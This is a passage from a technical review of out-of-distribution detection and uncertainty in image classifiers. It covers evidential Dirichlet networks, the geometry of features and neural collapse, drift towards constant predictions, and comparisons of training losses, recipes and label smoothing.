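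### Networks that output a distribution over probabilities

Evidential methods avoid the cost of running many networks. Like the prior networks of Malinin and Gales, a single network usually outputs the parameters α₁ to α_K of a Dirichlet distribution, whose density at class probabilities π₁ to π_K is proportional to

π₁^(α₁ - 1) × ... × π_K^(α_K - 1).

The predicted probability of class k is α_k/S, where S is the sum of the parameters, and S − K counts as evidence.

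Suppose an evidential network outputs Dirichlet parameters of (8, 1, 1) for one input and (800, 100, 100) for another. Both give predicted probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and a softmax output can't include more than these probabilities. But the Dirichlet parameters also give the total evidence, which is 7 for the first input and 997 for the second, and the standard deviation of the first class's probability, which falls from 0.12 to 0.013.

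The difficulty is how to train such a network, since the training labels are classes and not distributions over probabilities. A common loss for an example with label y is

average of -log π_y under Dir(α) + λ × KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, ..., 1)).

The first term, a logarithm, rewards distributions that favour the correct class. The second term, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, pulls the distribution towards a flat one. The method that introduced the name "evidential deep learning" uses squared error instead of the logarithm.

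Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that several objectives with different motivations are this same loss in other notation. One of them is the labelled-data part of the reversed prior-network objective. They also derive what the loss asks for. If the network can represent any function, the best parameters are

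α_k = 1 + P(k | x)/λ,

where P(k | x) is the correct class probability.

The total evidence is therefore 1/λ at every input. On the line with λ = 0.01, it is 100 at t = 0, at t = 5 and even at t = 50, where there are almost certainly no training examples. The confidence there is 101/102, or 0.990. The loss limits confidence but doesn't reduce the evidence where data are scarce.

An outlier term changes this. If the network also trains towards the flat distribution on outliers, with weight γ, the same kind of calculation gives a total evidence of

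(1/λ) × p_in / (p_in + γ p_out).

With λ = 0.01, γ = 1 and outliers spread evenly between -10 and 10, the evidence is 82 at t = 1 and 0.13 at t = 5. The result depends on the ratio between the densities of the training data and the chosen outliers, as with the outlier terms for ordinary classifiers.

Many evidential networks compute each α_k as the exponential of a logit, so α_k/S is the softmax and the theorem about ReLU networks applies to their confidence. Their total evidence also grows without limit along any ray where at least one logit does. Posterior networks avoid this by computing the evidence from a density model of the features, so the evidence falls to zero where that density does.

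### Can the evidence measure ignorance?

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as relevant data accumulate. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) uses a coin example to test whether evidential losses produce uncertainty that shrinks this way. A learner sees some tosses and reports a distribution over the coin's probability of heads.

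Without the second term, the best report is always a single value, the observed share of heads. For the usual losses, spreading the distribution around this value raises the average loss, so the learner reports complete certainty in it after ten tosses, or even after one.

The second term prevents this, but the loss applies it separately to each toss, so more tosses never reduce its relative weight. With λ = 0.01 and equal numbers of heads and tails, the best report has a standard deviation of 0.049 after either ten tosses or a million. Ordinary Bayesian inference from a flat prior would give 0.139 after ten tosses and 0.0005 after a million, so the evidential learner is overconfident at first and underconfident later.

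Shen and colleagues point out an error in the original proofs of this second criticism. Two of the three theorems treat the differential entropy of a single point as 0, when it is minus infinity. After correction, the theorem about small values of λ no longer holds, but the other holds in a stronger form. For every positive λ, the best distribution stays spread out no matter how much data there is.

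The simulation that accompanies the proofs also fits them poorly. For a fair coin and λ = 1, Bengs and colleagues report that the entropy of the best distribution fell from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000. It fell by about 1.6 bits for each tenfold increase in data, roughly the rate of ordinary Bayesian updating. This rate suggests that the simulation applied the second term once to the whole sample, not once per toss as the loss requires. The formula of Shen and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence against evidential losses than this simulation.

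Shen and colleagues also checked the prediction on real images. As they enlarged the training set, the evidential networks became more accurate, but their average epistemic uncertainty on test images stayed almost constant. Lowering λ generally improved detection of unfamiliar images. This makes sense if the total evidence acts mainly as a detection score, since a smaller λ sets a higher target for familiar inputs. But it is no reason to treat the total evidence as a measure of ignorance.

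In a 2023 follow-up, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman broadened the criticism, arguing that virtually no loss can reward a truthful distribution over probabilities. Shen and colleagues answer that this result covers only losses that compare the distribution with sampled labels. A network can instead learn from a target distribution, if one is available.

An ensemble can supply that target. In ensemble distillation, a single Dirichlet network learns to reproduce the spread of predictions from many separately trained networks. Shen and colleagues propose bootstrap distillation, which trains each of those networks on a different random subset of the data. With more data, the networks should agree more on familiar inputs, and the learned uncertainty did shrink in their experiments. Distillation saves computation only at test time, because all the networks still have to be trained first.

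### Results on unfamiliar images

Evidential methods may still detect unfamiliar inputs well despite this criticism, because a score can rank such inputs well without measuring uncertainty faithfully. Shen and colleagues compared several methods in 2024. The table shows AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-100, with differential entropy as the score.

| Method | House numbers (SVHN) | Tiny ImageNet |
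|---|---|---|
| Prior network, trained with outliers | 0.743 | 0.631 |
| Common loss above ("belief matching") | 0.685 | 0.702 |
| Posterior network | 0.794 | 0.720 |
| Evidential deep learning, squared error | 0.682 | 0.735 |
| Ensemble distillation | 0.820 | 0.832 |

The distilled ensemble was clearly the best of these, and neither outliers nor a density model gave the other methods a consistent advantage. On CIFAR-10, however, belief matching did better than bootstrap distillation on house numbers (96.9% against 94.6%) and slightly worse on Tiny ImageNet (85.3% against 85.6%). These figures are areas under the precision-recall curve, another summary of ranking quality, with mutual information as the score. The advantage of learning from many networks therefore depends on the dataset.

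More recent work represents ignorance in other ways. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) trains networks to assign belief to sets of classes, such as "cat or dog", and reports better detection of unfamiliar inputs than traditional approaches achieve. Manchingal also observes that studies tend to score Bayesian networks by mutual information and ensembles by variance, which makes their results hard to compare.

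## Do two-dimensional pictures describe image classifiers?

In the three-class example on the plane, the AUROC averaged over all directions fell from 0.38 to 0.07 as the unfamiliar cluster moved outwards. Softmax confidence usually does much better on real data. In earlier results collected by Pearce and colleagues, AUROCs ranged from about 0.78 to 0.99. In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured 0.994 for a CIFAR-100 network on handwritten digits, but only 0.714 on house numbers. Their ImageNet network scored 0.883 on plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist and 0.294 on ImageNet-O, which contains only photographs that a similar network had classified confidently.

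According to Pearce and colleagues, softmax confidence succeeds because a trained network's output layer tends to space its classes evenly and its earlier layers tend to pass on mainly the features that distinguish those classes.

### Evenly spaced classes

The output layer has a weight vector w_k for each class k. If its added constants are zero, the logit of class k is

w_k·z = ‖w_k‖ ‖z‖ cos θ_k,

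where z is the feature vector and θ_k is the angle between z and w_k. Pearce and colleagues prove that cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights is lowest when the weight vectors have equal lengths and point as far away from one another as possible, with each class's features in a tight cluster along its own weight vector. The proof assumes Gaussian clusters at a fixed distance from the origin, and at least K - 1 features for K classes.

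The angle between the weight vectors follows from symmetry. Vectors spread out in this way add up to zero. For K vectors of length 1, the squared length of the sum is K + K(K - 1) cos θ, where θ is the angle between any two of them, so

cos θ = -1/(K - 1).

This gives 120 degrees for three classes, about 96 degrees for ten and just over 90 degrees for a thousand.

Trained networks come fairly close to this arrangement. Pearce and colleagues examined five, from a small digit classifier to an ImageNet network with 1,000 classes. The constants were small, the weight vectors had similar lengths, and the angles between them were near the predicted value. When there were many classes, the vectors for related ones, such as dog breeds, were somewhat closer together.

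The same geometry appears in research on neural collapse, a pattern that emerges when training continues after the network has fitted every example. *MahaVar* (2026) explains that the features of each class converge towards a single point, and the class means move as far apart in angle as they can. Full collapse takes prolonged training, but the trend is visible well before then.

### How weak or unusual features lower confidence

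Suppose three classes have weight vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, and familiar images have features of length 6 along their class's direction. The table shows what happens to confidence when the features are shorter or point elsewhere. The last column uses a simplified formula from Pearce and colleagues,

confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (K - 1) exp(-c‖z‖ [cos θ_max + 1/(K - 1)])),

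where c is the common length of the weight vectors and cos θ_max is the cosine for the nearest class.

| Features | Logits | Confidence | Simplified formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 6, along a class direction | 6, -3, -3 | 0.99975 | 0.99975 |
| Length 1, along a class direction | 1, -0.5, -0.5 | 0.691 | 0.691 |
| Length 6, turned 50° towards another class | 3.86, 2.05, -5.91 | 0.859 | 0.998 |
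| Length 6, turned 80° out of the plane | 1.04, -0.52, -0.52 | 0.705 | 0.966 |

Short features lower confidence because halving a feature vector's length halves every logit, just as doubling the temperature would. Features that point between two classes lower confidence by bringing those classes' logits closer together. Features that point out of the plane match none of the classes, so all the logits shrink, which also lowers confidence.

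The simplified formula puts the four cases in the right order but badly overstates confidence for the last two. It assumes the features have a cosine of -1/(K - 1) with every class except the nearest, which isn't true of features that point between classes or out of the plane. Pearce and colleagues offer it as a mental model and say it trades accuracy for readability.

Even spacing matters because, without it, turning away from the nearest class can raise confidence. Pearce and colleagues give an example with weight vectors (0, 1), (-1, 0) and (1, 0). Features of (1, 0), which point in the third class's direction, give a confidence of 0.665. Features of (0.9, -0.44) have almost the same length but point about 26 degrees away from that direction. Their confidence is higher, at 0.700, because they also point further away from the first class.

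Pearce and colleagues tested whether spacing matters in practice by training a small network on three classes of digits with the output weights frozen in various arrangements. They then measured how well the network's uncertainty separated the digits from pictures of clothing.

| Output weights | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | 99.5% | 0.011 | 0.986 |
| Frozen, evenly spaced | 99.6% | 0.014 | 0.989 |
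| Frozen, "sandwich" | 99.5% | 0.360 | 0.716 |
| "Stack" | 99.3% | 0.276 | 0.695 |
| Frozen, "lopsided" | 99.2% | 0.079 | 0.736 |

The uneven arrangements barely changed accuracy but lowered AUROC by about 0.25. (The "stack" weights had to change during training because otherwise the optimisation tended to fail.) Part of the drop may come from the familiar images. The "sandwich" network's cross-entropy of 0.360 corresponds to a typical probability of only about 0.70 for the correct class, so its confidence was limited even on digits it classified correctly. That left less room for clothing to rank below them. This explanation works less well for the "lopsided" network, where the typical probability was about 0.92.

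### Layers that filter out unfamiliar patterns

Even spacing helps only if unfamiliar images produce features that are short or point in unusual directions. Pearce and colleagues argue that deep networks make this likely. A convolutional filter responds most strongly to a patch that matches its own pattern of weights, and training tunes the later filters to patterns that distinguish the known classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of these patterns, and rarely in a familiar combination. In ResNet-18 networks, the features of unfamiliar images tended to be shorter and less closely aligned with any class.

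To test the idea on more than a few chosen datasets, Pearce and colleagues shrank MNIST digits to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels. This leaves 2^81 possible images, and they drew 2^27 of them at random (about 134 million, which they round to 100 million). They looked at the five images per class with the highest confidence. All were noisy but contained features resembling digits.

So even among random patterns, the network was most confident about images that somewhat resembled the training data. But the test only concerns how the images ranked by confidence, not how confident the network was. It also covered only about one in 18 quadrillion possible images, so it could easily have missed fooling images like those Nguyen and colleagues found by deliberate search.

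Depth seems to strengthen the filtering. When Pearce and colleagues added convolutional layers to networks that classify images of digits and clothing, accuracy soon levelled off but the AUROC kept improving.

### Why the plane misleads

Pearce and colleagues argue that softmax confidence fails in two-dimensional tests because the tests are so simple. A network with two inputs has no patterns to extract, so its features are little more than a reshaped copy of the plane. Most outliers on the plane are also scaled-up training examples, so the ReLU theorem applies to them, whereas an unfamiliar photograph is seldom a scaled-up version of a familiar one.

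The number of features matters too. With three evenly spaced classes and two features, every feature vector lies in the plane spanned by the class directions. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 512 features, but its ten evenly spaced class directions span only nine dimensions. A vector in a random direction would have only about 13% of its length in those nine dimensions, and its logits would shrink in proportion. Real features don't point in random directions, partly because ReLU units never output negative values, but an image network still has many more ways to produce small logits than a network with two features.

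A map of confidence on the plane is therefore good evidence about the output layer and about inputs that can grow without limit, but poor evidence about how a deep network will respond to an unfamiliar photograph, which depends mostly on the layers that turn the photograph into features.

### What goes wrong on images

Softmax confidence can fail on images because it rises beyond the training data. Another possible cause is feature collapse, which Pearce and colleagues call feature overlap. In their example, a network trained on three classes of clothing, including ankle boots, consistently classified handwritten digits as boots with high confidence. The digits were among the boots in feature space, rather than beyond them.

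To estimate how much each cause contributes, Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and tested it on the other four. They compared the entropy of the softmax probabilities with the density of familiar features around an input, estimated with a mixture of Gaussians. The density score can flag features that lie far beyond a cluster, where softmax confidence is high. They therefore attributed the difference between the two scores' AUROCs to rising confidence, together with any overlap between the known classes, and the rest of the shortfall from a perfect AUROC to feature overlap.

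| Training set | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density | Points lost to rising confidence | Points lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.963 | 0.995 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.887 | 0.985 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.909 | 0.932 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.857 | 0.893 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.825 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 0.884 | 0.926 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

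The table above corrects one entry. Pearce and colleagues print 0.7 for feature overlap on CIFAR-10, but the value should be 10.7, because an AUROC of 0.893 is 10.7 points below a perfect score and only 10.7 gives their mean of 7.4. Their caption also names "cause 1" as the dominant cause of failure. Cause 1 is saturation, where confidence rounds to exactly 1 for many inputs, but their numbers show no loss from it in these networks. In both their text and their numbers, the dominant cause is feature overlap.

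The means hide a clear difference between datasets. For the two greyscale datasets, rising confidence did several times as much harm as feature overlap. For the three colour datasets, feature overlap did more harm, nearly nine times as much for CIFAR-100. The two-dimensional picture therefore describes the simplest images best.

The split is only approximate because it assumes the density estimate is perfect. Where the estimate is poor, the method counts the resulting errors as feature overlap, even if the features contain enough information to separate the images. Li and colleagues point out that the best way to measure distance between features depends on which unfamiliar inputs arrive, so some error of this kind is hard to avoid. However, Pearce and colleagues tuned the density model to maximise its AUROC, which would make feature overlap look smaller.

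Pre-training on a large dataset seems to reduce the overlap. Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet network on each of five datasets (satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers and bean leaves), again using the other four as unfamiliar inputs. The mean AUROC was 0.990 for confidence and almost 1 for density. But these datasets have little in common, and a satellite image is easy to distinguish from a cat. The datasets and architecture also changed along with the pre-training, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from pre-training.

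### Drift towards a constant answer

Kang and colleagues reached a similar view by studying how predictions change as inputs become less familiar. The predictions of their cross-entropy classifiers drifted towards the class frequencies in the training data. These frequencies are one example of the best constant answer, the output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to give the same output for every input. For squared error, the best constant answer is the average label. For a network that predicts a mean and a variance, it is the average label with a large variance.

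They trained networks with these three kinds of loss on photographs, medical images and product reviews. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. As the two became easier to distinguish, the networks' predictions moved closer to the best constant answer.

The networks that predicted a variance gave larger variances for less familiar inputs, so the results can't all be due to unfamiliar inputs making every output smaller. Smaller outputs would explain the cross-entropy results, because small logits give nearly equal probabilities.

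Most of these test sets contain familiar classes with a changed appearance, such as noisy photographs or sketches, rather than new classes. When a network loses confidence on a sketch of a dog, one of its classes is still the correct answer. The result for product reviews is also weaker than it looks, because Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network had misclassified, and networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar data.

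### Why the features shrink

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to how the signal from an unfamiliar input shrinks as it passes through the layers. A weight matrix responds more strongly to some directions in its input than to others, and training aligns the strong directions with the features of familiar inputs. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside these directions, so the layer's output is smaller, and the shrinkage compounds from layer to layer. If each of three layers halves the signal relative to a familiar input, features that would have had length 6 end up with length 0.75. In the three-class example, this lowers the confidence from 0.99975 to 0.606. As the signal shrinks, more of the output comes from the constants that the layers add.

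They checked each step on rotated digits and noisy CIFAR-10 images:

- In the later layers, the signal became weaker as the rotation or noise increased.
- A smaller share of the features lay along the strong directions of the next weight matrix.
- When they set the signal to zero at a late layer, so that only the constants contributed, the output was close to the best constant answer.

A 50-layer ImageNet network showed the same trends on sketches and artistic renditions. Smaller networks also showed these trends, whether they used batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

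Kang and colleagues link this to the margin results for ReLU networks without constants. In sufficiently deep and wide networks, gradient descent tends to find solutions whose weight matrices each respond to almost a single direction. They prove that if an unfamiliar input has little signal along that direction in even one layer, the final output is small too. They suggest, but don't prove, that unfamiliar inputs are likely to have this property because training never optimises the network for them. They also prove that a constant added at the output (a bias) depends only on the labels of the examples nearest the boundary, so it matches the best constant answer only if those labels are representative of the whole training set.

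### Training a network to abstain

A drift towards a constant is useful if the constant is a safe answer. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a task that has a reward of 1 for a correct class, -4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward of each option. With ten balanced classes, the best constant prediction is -3.5 for every class (0.1 × 1 - 0.9 × 4) and 0 for abstaining, so a network that drifts towards this prediction will abstain.

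If the network initially predicts a reward of 1 for its chosen class, that prediction falls below 0 after moving only 22% of the way to -3.5. On all four datasets tested, the network abstained more often as inputs became less familiar, and it earned much more reward than a standard classifier, which almost never abstained.

The standard classifier is a weak baseline, however, because it always chose the most probable class. Under these rewards, a classifier with accurate probabilities should abstain whenever its confidence is below 0.8. Kang and colleagues applied such a threshold only to an idealised classifier whose probabilities they had corrected on the unfamiliar data, and the reward network came fairly close to its performance. A more natural comparison would be a classifier with the same threshold but no access to unfamiliar data.

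### When confidence does not fall

Kang and colleagues also found inputs that don't follow this pattern. When they altered digits to mislead an MNIST network, the feature vectors became longer in every layer, and the predictions moved away from the best constant answer. This is probably because the alterations make an input more like the patterns the filters respond to.

Ordinary noise can have a similar effect. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs behaved as expected when the photographs were blurred. When isolated pixels were corrupted instead, its feature vectors grew longer and its estimates moved further from the average. It also predicted higher ages, and Kang and colleagues suggest that it mistook the rough texture for wrinkles. The effect of a change therefore depends on whether it weakens or strengthens the features the network uses, as well as on how unfamiliar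 the result is.

### Magnifying an image and replacing its content

The drift towards a constant is compatible with the ReLU theorem because magnifying an image strengthens the signal that reaches the output layer, while replacing its pattern usually weakens it. The unfamiliar image whose features had length 0.75 had a confidence of 0.606. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying every pixel by 8 would raise that confidence to 0.99975, but the result would be a valid image only if no original pixel was brighter than 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

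The low-dimensional picture still applies when inputs are measurements whose values can grow. Rocha and colleagues report that ensembles were confidently wrong far from their training data when predicting a wave whose frequency varies with distance from the centre. In such a task, a network has little opportunity to filter out unfamiliar patterns.

### Feature geometry since 2025

Recent work mostly supports the link between unfamiliar images and weak features. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with only two features, so a plot could show the whole feature space. With ordinary cross-entropy, the features of house numbers gathered near the origin instead of spreading along the decision boundaries. This two-dimensional picture describes an image classifier because its axes are learned features rather than inputs.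 But it may exaggerate the role of length, since a feature vector in two dimensions cannot point away from all the classes. In Wei and colleagues' full-sized CIFAR-10 network, the logits for house numbers were only about 15% shorter than those for familiar images.

Several detectors now rely on this geometry. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) explains that NECO measures the share of a feature vector's length that lies along the main directions of the familiar features. Unfamiliar features tend to be nearly at right angles to these directions, so their share is small. *BootOOD* (2025) blends familiar images to make artificial outliers. The blends have shorter features that point between classes, and the method trains an extra output to recognise the blends by the length of their features.

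It is less clear whether stronger neural collapse helps classifiers detect unfamiliar inputs. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that a loss that forces each class into a tighter cluster made detection worse. But *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) cites evidence that a simple classifier trained on a layer's features detects unfamiliar inputs better when the layer has collapsed more. Two papers also describe the same experiment by Haas and colleagues (2022) differently. *Don't Collapse Your Features* says they showed that normalising the features brings on collapse early and improves detection, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) says they observed that nearly collapsed features harm detection and that normalisation partly corrects this.

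Collapse may have two effects, which would reconcile these findings. Tight, evenly spaced clusters leave more room for unfamiliar images to fall between them, which lowers the network's confidence on those images. But a network that keeps only the differences between known classes may also discard what sets an unfamiliar image apart, causing the image's features to overlap with those of known classes.

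Peng and colleagues blame collapse for what they call a simplicity paradox, in which detectors recognise subtle unfamiliar images but miss simple ones such as handwritten digits. Their results suggest that this is mainly a problem for scores based on feature distance. For the CIFAR-100 network, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.434 on digits, worse than guessing, while softmax confidence had 0.994, its best result across the seven test sets. The filtering account predicts this high score, because a digit contains few of the patterns that distinguish CIFAR-100 classes. Softmax confidence did worst on house numbers and textures, at 0.714 each.

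For image classifiers, these results favour the account of Pearce and Kang and their colleagues over the view that confidence rises in every direction. The evidence from larger models is thin, partly because it is hard to say what is unfamiliar to them. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) makes this point about language models trained on huge amounts of text. To get inputs that were certainly unfamiliar, the paper used a small model trained from scratch on simple generated stories, then added typing errors, which the stories should not have contained.

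## Which training objective does best on standard benchmarks?

No loss does best on every standard image benchmark, but ordinary cross-entropy is hard to beat. The most direct comparison is by Genç and colleagues, who trained ResNet-18 networks with cross-entropy, prototype loss, triplet loss and average precision loss. They followed the OpenOOD protocol, which fixes the training sets and the test sets of unfamiliar images. They trained five networks for each loss on each training set, the largest of which, ImageNet-200, contains 200 of the ImageNet classes.

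| Training set | Loss | Accuracy (%) | Near-OOD AUROC (%) | Far-OOD AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 94.95 | 88.23 | 90.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | Prototype | 95.06 | 87.87 | 91.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Triplet | 93.56 | 88.85 | 92.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average precision | 94.93 | 88.80 | 92.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.10 | 80.94 | 80.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | Prototype | 78.18 | 79.95 | 79.85 |
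| CIFAR-100 | Triplet | 69.00 | 76.95 | 80.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | Average precision | 77.21 | 79.32 | 77.68 |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.66 | 83.54 | 91.16 |
| ImageNet-200 | Prototype | 86.07 | 80.78 | 89.73 |
| ImageNet-200 | Triplet | 68.12 | 74.44 | 84.70 |
| ImageNet-200 | Average precision | 86.71 | 82.47 | 90.54 |

On CIFAR-10, the four losses are within a point of one another on near-OOD images and within 1.4 points on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy leads by a point on near-OOD images, and triplet loss leads by 0.04 points on far-OOD images, which is far less than the variation between runs. On ImageNet-200, cross-entropy leads on both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

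Triplet loss has the best near-OOD score on CIFAR-10, at 88.85%, and by far the worst on ImageNet-200, at 74.44%. Its accuracy there is about 18 points below that of prototype loss, the next lowest, so these networks had trouble learning the classes. Genç and colleagues suggest that informative triplets are harder to form when there are many classes. They also describe their search over training settings as modest, so the result may partly reflect how hard triplet loss is to train, as well as the features it favours.

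Prototype loss gives slightly better classification than cross-entropy on both CIFAR datasets but doesn't consistently improve detection. A large improvement would have been surprising, because the differences between its squared distances are linear in the features, like the differences between logits in an ordinary output layer.

### One loss, one score

The main limit of this comparison is that the losses were not all tested with the same OOD score. Cross-entropy and average precision loss used the entropy of the softmax probabilities. Prototype loss used entropy on CIFAR-10 and confidence on the other two datasets. Triplet loss used the distance to the nearest training example. A difference between two rows of the table can therefore come from the loss, the score, or how well the two work together. Genç and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as a comparison of loss-score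 pairs.

The distance to the nearest training example could serve as a single detector for all four losses, since all four kinds of network produce features in which to measure it. The paper argues that a single detector would require further modelling choices, such as fitting a density to the features, but this distance needs no density model. Applying it to the cross-entropy networks would show whether triplet loss did well on CIFAR-10 because of its features or because of its score.

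*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) trained a ResNet-50 with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of images from the same class. The network had no classification layer, so the study could not apply any score that uses logits. Feature-based scores are therefore the natural choice for comparing networks trained with very different losses.

Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, avoid the problem by applying the same two OOD scores to every loss. They compare cross-entropy, focal loss, losses based on squared and absolute error, and a new loss of their own,

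loss = -log [p(y | x) / Σ p(y | x_j)],

where y is the correct class of x and the sum runs over all the images in the training batch. A network can't lower this loss by raising a class's probability on every image equally. It has to raise the probability on that class's own images relative to the rest of the batch.

With only a few thousand labelled images, the new loss gave better accuracy, calibration and OOD detection than the others. The support for it is purely experimental. Zhan and colleagues present the results as consistent with their theorem that, under a mild condition, only the true class probabilities minimise the new loss, but cross-entropy has the same property. The theorem also covers only inputs that the training distribution can produce, so it can't explain why two losses would behave differently on unfamiliar images.

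### The same network trained in 56 ways

The loss is only one part of a training recipe, which also includes the augmentation (random changes to the training images), the schedule and any regularisation. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested whole recipes by applying 21 detectors to each of 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, none of them designed for OOD detection. The eight OOD sets included near-OOD and far-OOD photographs, handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and the synthetic unit tests of Bitterwolf and colleagues.

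Averaged over all detectors and OOD sets, detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the level of the original ResNet-50 recipe, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level and -0.08 above it. Most of the networks below 76.19% were trained to resist adversarial inputs.

The decline doesn't show that higher accuracy itself harms detection. The AugMix recipe, which blends several altered copies of the same image, reached 77.63% accuracy and a mean AUROC of 89.72%, one of the best results in the study. The TorchVision 2 recipe had the highest accuracy, 80.92%, but a mean AUROC of only 74.33%. It combines label smoothing with several other techniques, so its result can't be attributed to any one of them.

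Krumpl and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributed to the variation in AUROC.

| Source of variation | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Type of OOD data | 34.22 |
| Pairing of model and detector | 21.05 |
| Model alone | 9.69 |
| Detector alone | 7.08 |

The rest of the variation comes from other combinations of these factors and from unexplained differences. When Krumpl and colleagues excluded the near-OOD sets, which are hard for every detector, the share due to the type of data fell to about 7%, and the share due to the pairing rose to about a third.

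The pairing of model and detector therefore matters more than either alone, so the limit of Genç and colleagues' study is serious. The false positive rates below (lower is better) show an example with iNaturalist photographs as the unfamiliar images. One detector scores each image by its largest logit, and the other, ReAct, caps unusually high feature activations before scoring.

| Recipe | Accuracy (%) | False positive rate at 95%, largest logit (%) | False positive rate at 95%, ReAct (%) |
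|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 76.19 | 30.62 | 16.75 |
| Mixup | 77.55 | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

ReAct is clearly better with the first three recipes but clearly worse with the last. A study that tested only the original recipe would have recommended ReAct without reservation. Krumpl and colleagues found that detectors based on distances or feature statistics were more stable across recipes. A smaller test on four vision transformers gave similar results.

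### Familiar images that the network gets wrong

Krumpl and colleagues measured how well each detector separated unfamiliar images from familiar images the network had classified correctly and, separately, from familiar images it had misclassified. They also measured how well each detector separated correct answers from mistakes on familiar images. The AUROCs below are averages over all 56 networks.

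| Score | Correct vs unfamiliar (%) | Misclassified vs unfamiliar (%) | Correct vs misclassified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.72 | 67.70 | 84.75 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 89.13 | 83.96 | 63.15 |
| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 50.03 |

Softmax confidence is slightly better than nearest-neighbour distance at telling unfamiliar objects from images the network classifies correctly, but much worse at telling them from images it misclassifies. A hard photograph of a known class often gets low confidence, as an unfamiliar object does, but its features may still lie close to those of training images. GRAM, which uses correlations between activations in many layers, performs almost equally well in both cases.

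This helps explain why detection by softmax confidence improves steeply with accuracy in the lower range. The overall AUROC is the average of the first two columns, weighted by the shares of correct and misclassified images. At 76% accuracy, it is about 85% for confidence and 88% for nearest-neighbour distance. If the values in the table stayed fixed, each extra percentage point of accuracy would add 0.23 points to the AUROC of confidence but only 0.05 to that of nearest-neighbour distance.

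The low value for confidence is a fault only for some purposes. An OOD benchmark penalizes a score for ranking a misclassified cat as less familiar than an unknown animal. Someone deciding which answers to check would want to see both, and confidence is much better than the other two scores at finding mistakes on familiar images.

### Why better calibration can harm detection

Several common training techniques aim to make a classifier's confidence match its accuracy on familiar images. This doesn't necessarily improve detection of unfamiliar images, because AUROC depends only on how the inputs' scores rank.

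Suppose a classifier gets 90% of familiar inputs right, with a confidence of 0.99 on each of them and 0.95 on every unfamiliar input. Its calibration error on familiar inputs is 9 percentage points, and its AUROC for separating familiar from unfamiliar inputs is 1. If a new training method lowers the confidence to 0.90 on familiar inputs and 0.92 on unfamiliar ones without changing the accuracy, the calibration error and the AUROC both fall to zero.

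Real changes are less extreme, and their effect on the ranking depends on how they change the logits and features.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the target for the correct class from 1 to 1 - α + α/K, and the target for every other class from 0 to α/K, where K is the number of classes and α is often about 0.1. This stops the weights from growing without limit. For a linear classifier with training points at -1 and +1 and α = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a weight of 2.94, where the confidence at both points is 0.95. The logit difference still grows with distance, so the confidence at x = 5 is 0.9999996.

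In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) explain how smoothing can also worsen the ranking. Compared with cross-entropy, it adds a downward push on the logit of the predicted class of

α(q - 1/K),

where q is the true probability that the prediction is correct. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the push is 0.09 when the prediction is certainly right and 0.04 when it has an even chance of being right. When the prediction is certainly wrong, the push is slightly upwards, at 0.01. Smoothing therefore lowers the largest logit most on the inputs that deserve high confidence.

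Smoothing shrinks every target towards 1/K by the same rule, so a network that fitted its smoothed targets perfectly would keep its confidences in the same order. Smoothing harms this order because real networks fit some inputs much better than others. To test this, Xia and colleagues mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same classes and accepted only the 10% of images with the highest confidence.

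| Smoothing, α | Sketches accepted | Errors on accepted photographs (%) | Errors on accepted sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 1,148 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 1,666 | 2.3 | 17.8 |
| 0.2 | 2,280 | 3.3 | 24.1 |
| 0.3 | 2,362 | 3.8 | 27.4 |

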